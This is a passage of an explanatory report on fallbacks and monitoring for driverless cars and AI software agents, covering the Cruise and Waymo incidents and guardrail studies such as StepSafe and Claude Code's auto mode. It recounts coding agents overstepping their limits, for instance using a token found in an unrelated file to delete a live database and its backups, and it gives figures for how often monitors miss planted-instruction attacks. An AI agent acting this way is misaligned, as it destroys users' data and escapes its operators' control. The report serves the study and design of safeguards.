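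The crash shows that a fallback that depends on a diagnosis can do severe harm when the diagnosis is wrong. It also supports the rule that a car that hits something it can't identify should stay still until somebody has checked. This rule would have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact, and the taxi had all the information it needed to follow it.

### What "minimal risk condition" leaves out

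The taxi was pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the industry's definition of this term requires only that stopping reduces the risk of a crash, not that the remaining risk is the lowest available. The document that contains the definition also states that safety is outside its scope.

The definition of a minimal risk condition covers where a car ends up but not how it gets there. If the taxi had completed its manoeuvre, it would have dragged a woman for up to 100 feet and still met the definition by stopping at the side of the road. A useful fallback has to be safe along the whole path, as Hobbs and colleagues require in their simulation. Koopman adds that after a collision a car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath it.

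Koopman suggests that heavy criticism of Cruise's cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them pull over immediately. The investigation doesn't confirm this. If it is true, a rule meant to reduce a frequent, minor harm made a rare, severe one more likely.

### Choosing between slowing, holding, stopping and handing over

Bloomfield and colleagues list four kinds of recovery action: correcting the course, continuing with reduced speed or capability, halting temporarily, and aborting the task. They also warn that monitors that intervene too readily can make the wider system unsafe. A response that suits one machine can be dangerous for another, or for the same machine a hundred metres further on.

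| Response | Useful when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The alarm may be false, or the system needs time to check | Fast traffic is close behind, or an aircraft needs its speed to stay in the air |
| Hold: hover, circle or remain stopped | A slower model or a person may soon resolve the doubt | Fuel or battery is running out, or the place itself is dangerous |
| Stop | The machine can reach a place where standing still is safe | It would stop on a railway crossing, in a fast lane or on an active runway |
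| Hand over to a person | Someone is ready and has enough time | The danger will arrive before the person understands the situation |

Slowing down is usually the best first response because it gains time and leaves the other responses available. Hobbs and colleagues use "viability" for the requirement that an action leave at least one safe action available afterwards. Handing over to a person doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because the machine has to stay safe until the person takes control. It still needs to slow down or hold in the meantime. The Cruise taxi requested remote help but didn't wait for an answer.

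Designers can choose between holding and moving with the same kind of cost rule that sets an alarm threshold. Suppose a car has just hit something. Let p be the probability that a person is underneath, H the harm of dragging them, and C the cost of blocking the lane until someone has checked. Moving is justified only if

p × H < C.

If H is 10,000 times C, the car should move only if p is below 0.01%. A car that has hit something it can't identify has no basis for that much confidence. But if it has stopped on a railway crossing with a train approaching, C also includes the likely deaths in a second collision, and moving may be right. A fallback that works without a diagnosis may therefore still need some information about the car's surroundings. Knowing that the car is on a railway crossing is much easier than working out what it has hit.

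Stopping can also be dangerous because of what the machine is doing. An industrial robot that freezes while pressing someone against a wall keeps pressing, so its fallback should release the pressure. A software agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and the steps already taken may be hard to undo. Cars in a fleet that each stop for a sensible reason can together block a city's streets, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut.

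If no response would be safe in a particular place, the designers have to deal with the problem before the machine gets there. Careful drivers don't enter a railway crossing until they can see room on the other side. The simulated drone followed a similar rule and didn't start crossing the road until it could reach the far side.

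## Stopping software agents before an irreversible action

A software agent can usually be paused before it acts without harm to anyone. A language model proposes an action, such as a shell command or a payment, then other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. The software can hold each proposed action for as long as a check takes. A monitor that takes six seconds to answer, which is far too slow for a car in traffic, only makes an agent slower.

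For an agent, the last intervention time is therefore a step in its task rather than a time on the clock. Once the agent begins that step, seconds matter again, and very few may remain in which to intervene.

### Two deletions in 2026

In late April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent ran in the programming tool Cursor, on the model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when its credentials failed to match. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume. The disruption lasted 30 hours.

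Railway, the company that hosted the database, recovered the data. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version of events. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the same deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately.

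A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay in the API would have made it easy to undo. A monitor could also have blocked the request, but only by recognising that the agent had no permission to use a token it happened to find.

*'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK attributed the deletion to mishandled Windows junctions (*AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*). A junction is a folder that acts as a link to another folder, so a program that deletes everything inside one can delete files elsewhere.

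At that rate, a person who took 20 seconds to notice and react would have lost more than 9,000 files. A check before the command ran would have come early enough, but a monitor without information about the junctions might not have flagged the command. A recent backup would have limited the damage.

### Checking before execution and reviewing afterwards

| | Check before each action | Review afterwards |
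|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits for each verdict | None for the agent |
| Cost | One judgement for every checked action | One judgement per run, or per sampled run |
| Evidence | The request, the history and the proposed action | The same, plus what each action did |
| Harm it can prevent | The action itself | Repeat incidents, and any harm that is still reversible |

Reviewers have better evidence after an action has run, but by then it would have been too late to save the PocketOS database unless the deletion could be undone. Checking every action beforehand is slow and expensive. A sensible compromise is to check irreversible actions before they run and review reversible ones afterwards.

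Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that follows this principle. In auto mode, the monitor, a language model, approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. The agent can read and search files without a check because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without a check because developers can review the edits in version control. The monitor checks most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

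The monitor works in two stages to save time. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second reduced this to 0.4%.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained one small guardrail model to judge both proposed actions and completed runs. Its average accuracy was 84.8% for proposed actions and 83.0% for completed runs. The test sets were different, so these figures don't show that judging actions in advance is easier, but they do suggest that it is feasible.

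Zheng and colleagues also tested StepGuard with a working agent, on tasks where an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. StepGuard cut the average success rate of these attacks by 77.3%, while the agent's success rate on its intended tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points.

Guardrails seem to help less with hazards that come from the state of the computer. In *OSGuard* (2026), an agent without a guardrail completed 62.2% of tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. The strongest guardrail reduced unsafe completions only modestly and didn't increase the number of tasks completed safely. The two deletions resemble these hazards more than they resemble attacks.

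### StepSafe's three landmarks

Most guardrails learn whether an action is unsafe, but not when to intervene. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained one to do both. They mark three landmarks in every unsafe run:

- **The signal, s,** is the first step at which the risk is visible.
- **The boundary, b,** is the step that breaks the rule.
- **The last preventable step, h,** is the latest step at which an intervention still prevents the harm.

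These steps always come in the order s ≤ b ≤ h, and two or all three can be the same step. Suppose an agent is preparing a report for an outside firm, and company policy forbids putting customer records in outgoing documents. At step 4 the agent opens a file of customer records that the report doesn't need, at step 6 it copies the records into the report, and at step 7 it emails the report. Here s = 4, b = 6 and h = 7. In the PocketOS case, the signal was probably the search for a token, and the last preventable step was the deletion request.

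Before each action, StepSafe chooses to continue, ask or stop. "Continue" lets the action run, "ask" pauses the agent for clarification, and "stop" blocks the action. *DreamGuard* (2026) offers a similar choice between passing, holding and blocking. During training, the score for each choice depends on the stage of the run:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
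| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if the harm is still preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the example, StepSafe should let steps 1 to 3 run, ask at steps 4 and 5, and stop the agent at step 6 or 7. Asking early is better than stopping because the agent may have a good reason to open the file. By step 7, only stopping earns a positive score.

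### How Gu and colleagues trained StepSafe

The researchers started with Qwen3, an open language model, in versions with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The training went as follows:

1. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Luna, marked the landmarks in recorded runs from two existing collections, along with the kind of violation and its cause.
2. GPT-5.6 wrote 512 more unsafe runs to cover rare violations. Each has a safe twin that is identical until the boundary, where one detail differs, such as the recipient of a message.
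3. StepSafe learned the basic task from 2,402 examples of single steps with the correct answer.
4. It then practised on 3,184 recorded runs, with eight attempts at each. The software scored every choice using the table above.

In the last stage, the software compares each choice only with the other attempts at the same step. Its advantage, A, is its score minus the average score of the others. Suppose four attempts reach a step between the signal and the boundary, and they choose continue, ask, ask and stop. Their scores are −1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The advantage of asking is

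A = 1 − (−1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83.

The advantage is 0.17 for stopping to ask and −1.83 for continuing, so training makes stopping more likely and continuing much less likely. A single score for the whole run would be less fair, because a correct decision to continue at step 2 would lose credit if StepSafe missed the danger at step 7.

StepSafe also learned from its false alarms. When it repeatedly flagged the same kind of harmless action, it generated a rule explaining why the action was acceptable. The software kept the rule only if the rule cleared at least half of the false alarms it was tested on and none of the similar real violations. During training, a copy of the model that was given these rules and the correct answers guided StepSafe's reasoning.

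The researchers paired unsafe runs with safe runs of the same task to check whether StepSafe had learned more than which tasks look risky. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model judged both runs correctly in 36.4% of pairs, and the trained model did so in 75.5%.

### StepSafe's results

Gu and colleagues tested StepSafe and other monitors on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. The middle column gives the share of unsafe runs in which the monitor had not intervened by the last preventable step.

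| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left undisturbed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe, 8B | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, 4B | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 75.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.0% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75.6% | 48.7% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

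ShieldAgent failed on the fewest unsafe runs, but it interrupted nearly two-thirds of the safe ones. Both ShieldAgent and AgentDoG judge whole runs, and neither seems to work well on runs still in progress. Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of the unsafe runs at some point, but only 24.4% before it was too late.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, beat the 8B version of StepSafe on both measures. StepSafe's main advantage is that it is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, but it interrupted a quarter of safe runs. If one run in 100 were unsafe, about 97% of the runs it interrupted would be safe.

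The researchers also examined when each monitor first intervened, using 1,260 unsafe runs with at least one action before the harmful one. The 8B version missed 10.9% of these, half its overall miss rate, which suggests that it did worse when the agent's first action was the harmful one. In 29.3% of the runs, it first intervened at the last step at which the harm could be prevented. Intervening this late can still prevent the harm because an agent's action can't run until the monitor approves it, whereas a car that waited so long would have no margin for error.

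These results come from recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent would have finished its work after an interruption. Most of the runs were short, with few actions before the harm, whereas agents often work for hours. Language models marked and checked the landmarks without human annotators. This is less of a concern because, for 12 of the 14 monitors, the share of unsafe runs caught in time was within 2.3 percentage points of the share caught according to the benchmarks' own labels.

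### Kinds of violation missing from training

Gu and colleagues used the 512 additional runs to fill gaps in their list of violations. This is a sensible way to build a better monitor, but they report no test in which they withheld a whole kind of violation from training. The 21.7% failure rate therefore applies mostly to new examples of listed violations, and the rate for an unlisted kind could be much higher.

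The paper doesn't report separate results for environmental harm or for violations caused by a faulty company policy. Both remained almost absent from the training data, so such results would have given some idea of how StepSafe handles unfamiliar violations.

Other studies give reason for caution. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, built a deliberately crude classifier based only on which tool the agent is about to use. It labels an action unsafe if most actions with that tool were unsafe in the training data. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). The score was 0.901 when the training data covered the same areas of work as the test, and 0.495 when they withheld a whole area, such as banking, from the training data.

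A guardrail could do well on familiar tasks by learning only which tools are usually dangerous. StepSafe's paired runs make this shortcut less reliable, because the safe run in a pair often uses the same tool as the unsafe one.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found a similar drop in the performance of Llama Guard 3, a widely used guardrail designed to detect harmful text. It missed 15% of violations in a curated set but 46% of attacks that planted instructions for an agent. It blocked about the same share of harmless actions in both tests, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the difference.

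### Rules that nobody stated

A monitor can also fail because nobody has told it what the agent may do. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the monitors built into the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the monitor approved the deletion.

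Overall, the monitors approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark allowed. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stronger models didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its monitor, Claude Code missed one of 24 forbidden actions instead of ten, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage, which the software treats as a block. This setup also blocked far more permitted actions.

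The researchers then added a sentence or so to each request, stating which part of the system, whose files and which project the agent could change.

| Monitor | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stating the rules helped the agents even more than the monitors. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

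This is a large effect, but the test was designed to be ambiguous, and the researchers took the added rules from its answer key. Real users will write less complete rules. Still, they can write a rule such as "change only my own files in the test environment" without foreseeing a particular accident, and that rule would also have covered the PocketOS deletion.

Some errors remained after the researchers stated the rules. Codex's monitor rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one set of results, it approved 16 of 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium-risk, nearly always noting that the effects were small or reversible. Designers need to specify whether low risk can excuse a lack of permission.

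A monitor may also need to see what the agent has read. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while an earlier search result shows who owns it. When given the rules, the models that Yang and colleagues tested missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without the search results and 4% with them. But Anthropic hides such results from its monitor because they could contain an attacker's instructions. Designers have to accept one of these risks or find a way to give the monitor ownership details without free text.

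### Anthropic's figures for Claude Code

Anthropic has published more figures on its monitor than most developers have. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the first three results in the table, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the fourth, for a later version.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
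| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | Missed 11% |

People did much worse on the last test, approving more than 86% of the same commands. The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidents such as the PocketOS deletion, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the project's history.

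These miss rates are much lower than the 54% that Yang and colleagues measured for Claude Code in normal use. The commands in the last test were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the deletions in their study were forbidden only by an unstated rule.

Updating the monitor also worked reasonably well against some new attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that the monitor missed, and Anthropic strengthened it against them. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

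Results from real use are encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took an action with serious consequences that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

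Anthropic also describes three incidents that the monitor prevented inside the company. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers and queue deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Few developers would think to list that response to a failed upload, but a general rule against sending data outside the company covers it.

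When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is available. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one extra attempt. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Measures that need no recognition of the danger

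Some measures limit the harm whether or not a monitor notices anything wrong.

**Narrow permissions** can prevent an agent with access only to a staging environment from deleting the live database, however badly it misunderstands its task. But an agent's real permissions include every password and token it can find. The PocketOS agent's task was confined to staging, but this failed because the agent could read a file containing a more powerful token. Railway now offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived tokens and doesn't store them on the user's disk.

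**Delays before irreversible steps** give people more time to intervene. When Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to the API, permanent loss could be prevented up to two days after a deletion request, rather than only before it. Reviewing requests after they are made can then prevent harm that previously only a prior check could prevent. The delay still has to be longer than the time people take to notice the problem. A deletion on Friday evening would become permanent on Sunday evening, before most office staff returned.

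A delay also has to cover every route to the action. Railway already had one in its dashboard, but the agent used the API. Abdelwahab summarises the company's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway's staged changes similarly collect proposed changes so that someone can review them together before any take effect.

**Backups** limit how much data an agent can destroy. With hourly backups, a deletion destroys at most about an hour of work, if the agent can't delete the backups too. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the volume also deleted its backups. Railway has since added a delay to backup deletion, and it keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster.

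**Spending limits** cap financial losses without the need to judge whether a payment is legitimate. The limit should apply to the total as well as to each payment. An agent limited to $500 per payment can still lose nearly $10,000 by making 20 payments of $499, whereas a daily limit of $1,000 caps the loss at $1,000 a day.

All of these measures have drawbacks. Narrow permissions can prevent an agent from finishing legitimate work, and a low spending limit can block an urgent purchase. Delays can also do harm, since an agent responding to a break-in may have to cancel a stolen password immediately. Designers should therefore exempt some urgent actions, preferably ones that are easy to reverse.

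Disclosure is the hardest harm to reverse, because a backup can restore a deleted file but can't undo a leak. Holding outgoing messages for a few minutes gives a monitor or a person time to cancel them, but once a message has been sent, any response can only reduce the damage. Actions that send data outside an organisation therefore need to be checked beforehand, even when everything else the agent does is reversible.

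## Bringing in a human operator

A person can often make sense of a situation that matches no catalogue entry, but people are slower than software and their attention wanders. Designers can have someone watch the system constantly, take over when an alarm sounds, or answer questions the system sends.

| The person's job | Time the person needs | What the system does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Watch constantly | A second or more to notice and act, and far longer if distracted | Carries on with whatever it is doing, however dangerous |
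| Take over after an alarm | About 3 seconds on average for a driver, though some are much slower | Has to stay safe, usually by slowing down |
| Answer questions | Seconds if somebody is free, but many minutes if there is a backlog | Has to wait somewhere safe, and needs a default in case no answer comes |

Uber's test car in Tempe relied on constant watching, and its software's alert came far too late to help the operator.

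Sending questions to a human operator suits software agents because they can usually wait for an answer. The operator may still answer wrongly; in Anthropic's test, for example, people approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

### How long drivers take to regain control

Most of the research concerns cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to the driver when they reach their limits. Until then, the driver may be watching a video. The takeover time is how long the driver needs to regain control after the car signals a handover, and the time budget is how long the car allows.

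*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines the results of 129 studies. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included a sound or a vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking at something else. Drivers who had already done one takeover in the experiment were also faster, so experiments with repeated takeovers may understate the time a driver needs on the road, where months could pass between requests.

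In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review 100 articles on the subject. They cite an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds over 520 cases, with study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Another set of 1,143 takeovers, from four manufacturers, averaged 1.14 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a time budget based on the average would be too short for many people. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) make the same point about the 129 studies and note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

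The table shows what these times mean for a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph). With the brakes from the earlier example, the car needs 34.6 m to stop once the driver presses the pedal.

| Takeover time | Distance before the driver acts | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | 23 m | 57 m |
| 2.72 s | 54 m | 89 m |
| 10 s (a slow driver) | 200 m | 235 m |

A driver who isn't already watching the road can't take over in time to avoid an obstacle that appears 30 m ahead. The car has to brake by itself, or the monitor has to detect the danger much earlier.

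### Reacting is not the same as understanding

Some researchers measure takeover time up to the moment the driver is physically ready, for example with both hands on the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure it up to the first deliberate input, which studies usually define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. They report that the time to physical readiness varies little between situations, possibly because getting ready is largely a reflex.

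*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes an experiment that measured drivers' reaction time separately from the time they then spent controlling the car. Thirty people drove a simulator through 18 scenarios, which differed in visibility, the gap to the car ahead and that car's acceleration. They took 3.12 seconds to react on average, and none of the three factors significantly affected this time. The gap and the other car's acceleration did affect how long they spent controlling the car afterwards. Drivers seem to react at about the same speed whatever the situation, and adjust to it after reacting.

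*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023) similarly divided takeovers into reaction, control and recovery. Its 40 drivers had either 3 or 5 seconds to avoid an obstacle. Three seconds is slightly less than the average reaction time in the other experiment, so a driver who reacted at that speed would have had no time left to steer.

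Understanding may also matter more than speed. In *Highly automated driving*, a study of which drivers collided during takeovers, working memory mattered most for success, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. This makes sense if the hard part is building a picture of the surrounding traffic from nothing. Even a deliberate input doesn't prove that the driver has that picture, since people can brake before they know why, so takeover times are best treated as the minimum a driver needs.

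An earlier warning helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues find that takeovers go better when drivers have more time than they need, but worse again when they have much too long. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. This is sensible but difficult, because they count 23 factors that affect takeover time. The car would also have to estimate how long it has before the danger arrives, which it often can't do in an unprecedented situation.

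### Attention during long periods of monitoring

Someone who watches constantly could act sooner because they don't have to wait for a takeover request, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Liang and colleagues also list prolonged passive monitoring as a cause of fatigue, which leaves drivers with less mental capacity to work out what is happening.

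Real dangers are much rarer than Mackworth's double jumps. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example of false alarms, someone who watches one car for 2,000 hours a year will encounter one every five years. They may well be looking elsewhere when it happens. Blaming them won't make the next operator more attentive, so a design that depends on constant attention needs a way to check that the operator is paying attention and a fallback for when they aren't.

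### Remote assistance

Makers of driverless taxis use remote assistance, in which a distant employee gives the car advice or permission. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's staff respond to requests rather than monitoring cars continuously, and that the car can reject their advice.

This avoids long, uneventful monitoring, but it works only if the car detects that it needs help. Nothing would have prompted Uber's software to request advice about a pedestrian it predicted would stay out of the way. A separate monitor can catch some of these cases by sending the request itself, for instance when several copies of the driving network disagree.

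The car also has to be safe until the answer arrives, because even help that comes within seconds can be too late, as it was in the Cruise crash. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, says that if a truck's request goes unanswered, the truck will perform a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Most companies do not let remote staff drive. Tesla is an exception, although its letter describes this as a last resort, with a maximum speed of 10 mph. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a connection delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 13.4 m/s covers 4 m in that time. The report adds that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

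A quick response doesn't help if the advice is wrong. The same report describes a Waymo that passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies in the investigation had given assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject advice to drive into an object that its sensors detect, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself.

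### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but in some cases a car first requested confirmation from remote staff and waited for an answer.

Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, but the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and resumed it the next day.

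At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some accounts reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that was the number of stops. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

At least three of the cars still directly hindered emergency responders, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders, so the people who could have moved the cars were hard to reach when they were most needed.

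Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. Koopman told Fortune that the episode was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

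The two accounts are compatible, and Koopman's criticism seems fair. The catalogue included a dark signal, with a response that worked thousands of times, but apparently not the combination of a citywide outage, a large fleet and a limited number of staff. Smith speculated that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse, and noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. The order of the answers then matters, because answering a car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until the car in front has moved.

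The power outage was foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, told Axios that "California loses power all the time" (*Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

### A queue of 1,000 cars

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly such a backlog can form. The average number of operators that a fleet keeps busy is

number of cars × questions per car per hour × hours per question.

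Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each question takes an operator 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one question every two hours. This occupies

1,000 × 0.5 × 1/120 ≈ 4 operators.

The company employs 20 to be safe. Then the power fails, and each car sends a question every five minutes, or 12 an hour. The fleet now needs

1,000 × 12 × 1/120 = 100 operators.

The 20 operators can answer 2,400 questions an hour, but 12,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by 9,600 an hour, or 160 a minute.

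The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send another question. Suppose each car stops until it gets its answer and then drives for five minutes before its next question. After ten minutes, nearly 700 cars have stopped. The backlog eventually levels off with about 780 cars waiting, 20 receiving an answer and only 200 driving. Each car then waits almost 20 minutes for an answer that takes 30 seconds to give.

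Doubling the staff to 40 would still leave about 560 cars waiting. Removing the need for most of the questions would help much more. If one operator can confirm that every signal in a district is dark, the cars there don't need a separate answer for each junction.

The company in this example wrongly treated the cars as independent. When 1,000 cars run into unrelated problems, the fleet sends about 500 questions an hour, and by chance alone the number would rarely fall outside a range of 430 to 570. On that evidence, 20 operators seem more than enough. But the cars share a city, a power grid and the same software, so an event that confuses one of them is likely to confuse hundreds at the same time. Unprecedented events often affect many machines at once, and this is when each machine is most likely to need a person.

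A fleet therefore needs its own monitor, which tracks the number of requests as well as the individual cars. In the example, it would have only a few minutes to raise the alarm. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. Waymo's filing says that the company has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. These changes are useful for power cuts but would help less in an earthquake or a flood, when the cars would send different requests. An alert on the total number of requests, regardless of subject, would cover more kinds of emergency.

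The fleet also needs a fallback. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey in its letter that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Reducing the number is comparable to slowing down a single car, and it works best early on, while most of the cars can still reach somewhere safe to park.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and none disclosed how often remote staff intervene. This is the most important missing number, because without it nobody outside a company can calculate how many operators a fleet needs.

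Waymo gave more detail on staffing than most. It had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time, about half of them in the Philippines, for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. If every question took 30 seconds, 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour, which is one per car every 21 minutes. That is probably plenty on a normal day, especially since Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone replies. But if all 829 cars in the blackout area had each sent a question every five minutes, they would have sent nearly 10,000 an hour, more than the staff could answer even if no other cars needed help. The actual rate of requests during the blackout is not public.

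The companies were more willing to discuss network delays. Markey's report gives average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds. Waymo's median was 150 milliseconds for staff in the US and 250 for staff abroad, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Aurora and Tesla provided no figures.

These figures leave out most of the wait. Waymo's exclude the time it takes to assign a request to someone and the time that person takes to read and answer it. The whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, according to Waymo's letter, but an average doesn't show how long the worst waits are. During the blackout, the extra tenth of a second of delay to the Philippines was trivial compared with stops of two minutes or more.

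### Proposals for regulation

Most of the new rules concern emergency services. KQED reports that a California law required companies to run a phone line by 1 July 2026 on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A later state law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas introduced licensing and required emergency response plans. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in Congress to set national standards for how driverless cars behave around emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets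 robotaxis* (2026).

A fine gives companies a reason to prepare, but 30 minutes is far too long for a patient in an ambulance. The 30-second phone rule suits an emergency better, although it requires only that somebody answer. San Francisco's fire department told the city's supervisors that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car even after firefighters reach them.

Markey wants federal standards for remote assistance itself. His report emphasises driving licences, overseas staff and network delays. These may matter for individual mistakes, such as the one with the school bus, but a fleet could meet strict rules on all three and still block a city, because none of them concerns the queue for assistance. A limit on how long cars wait during a surge and a ban on waiting in traffic lanes would be more relevant.

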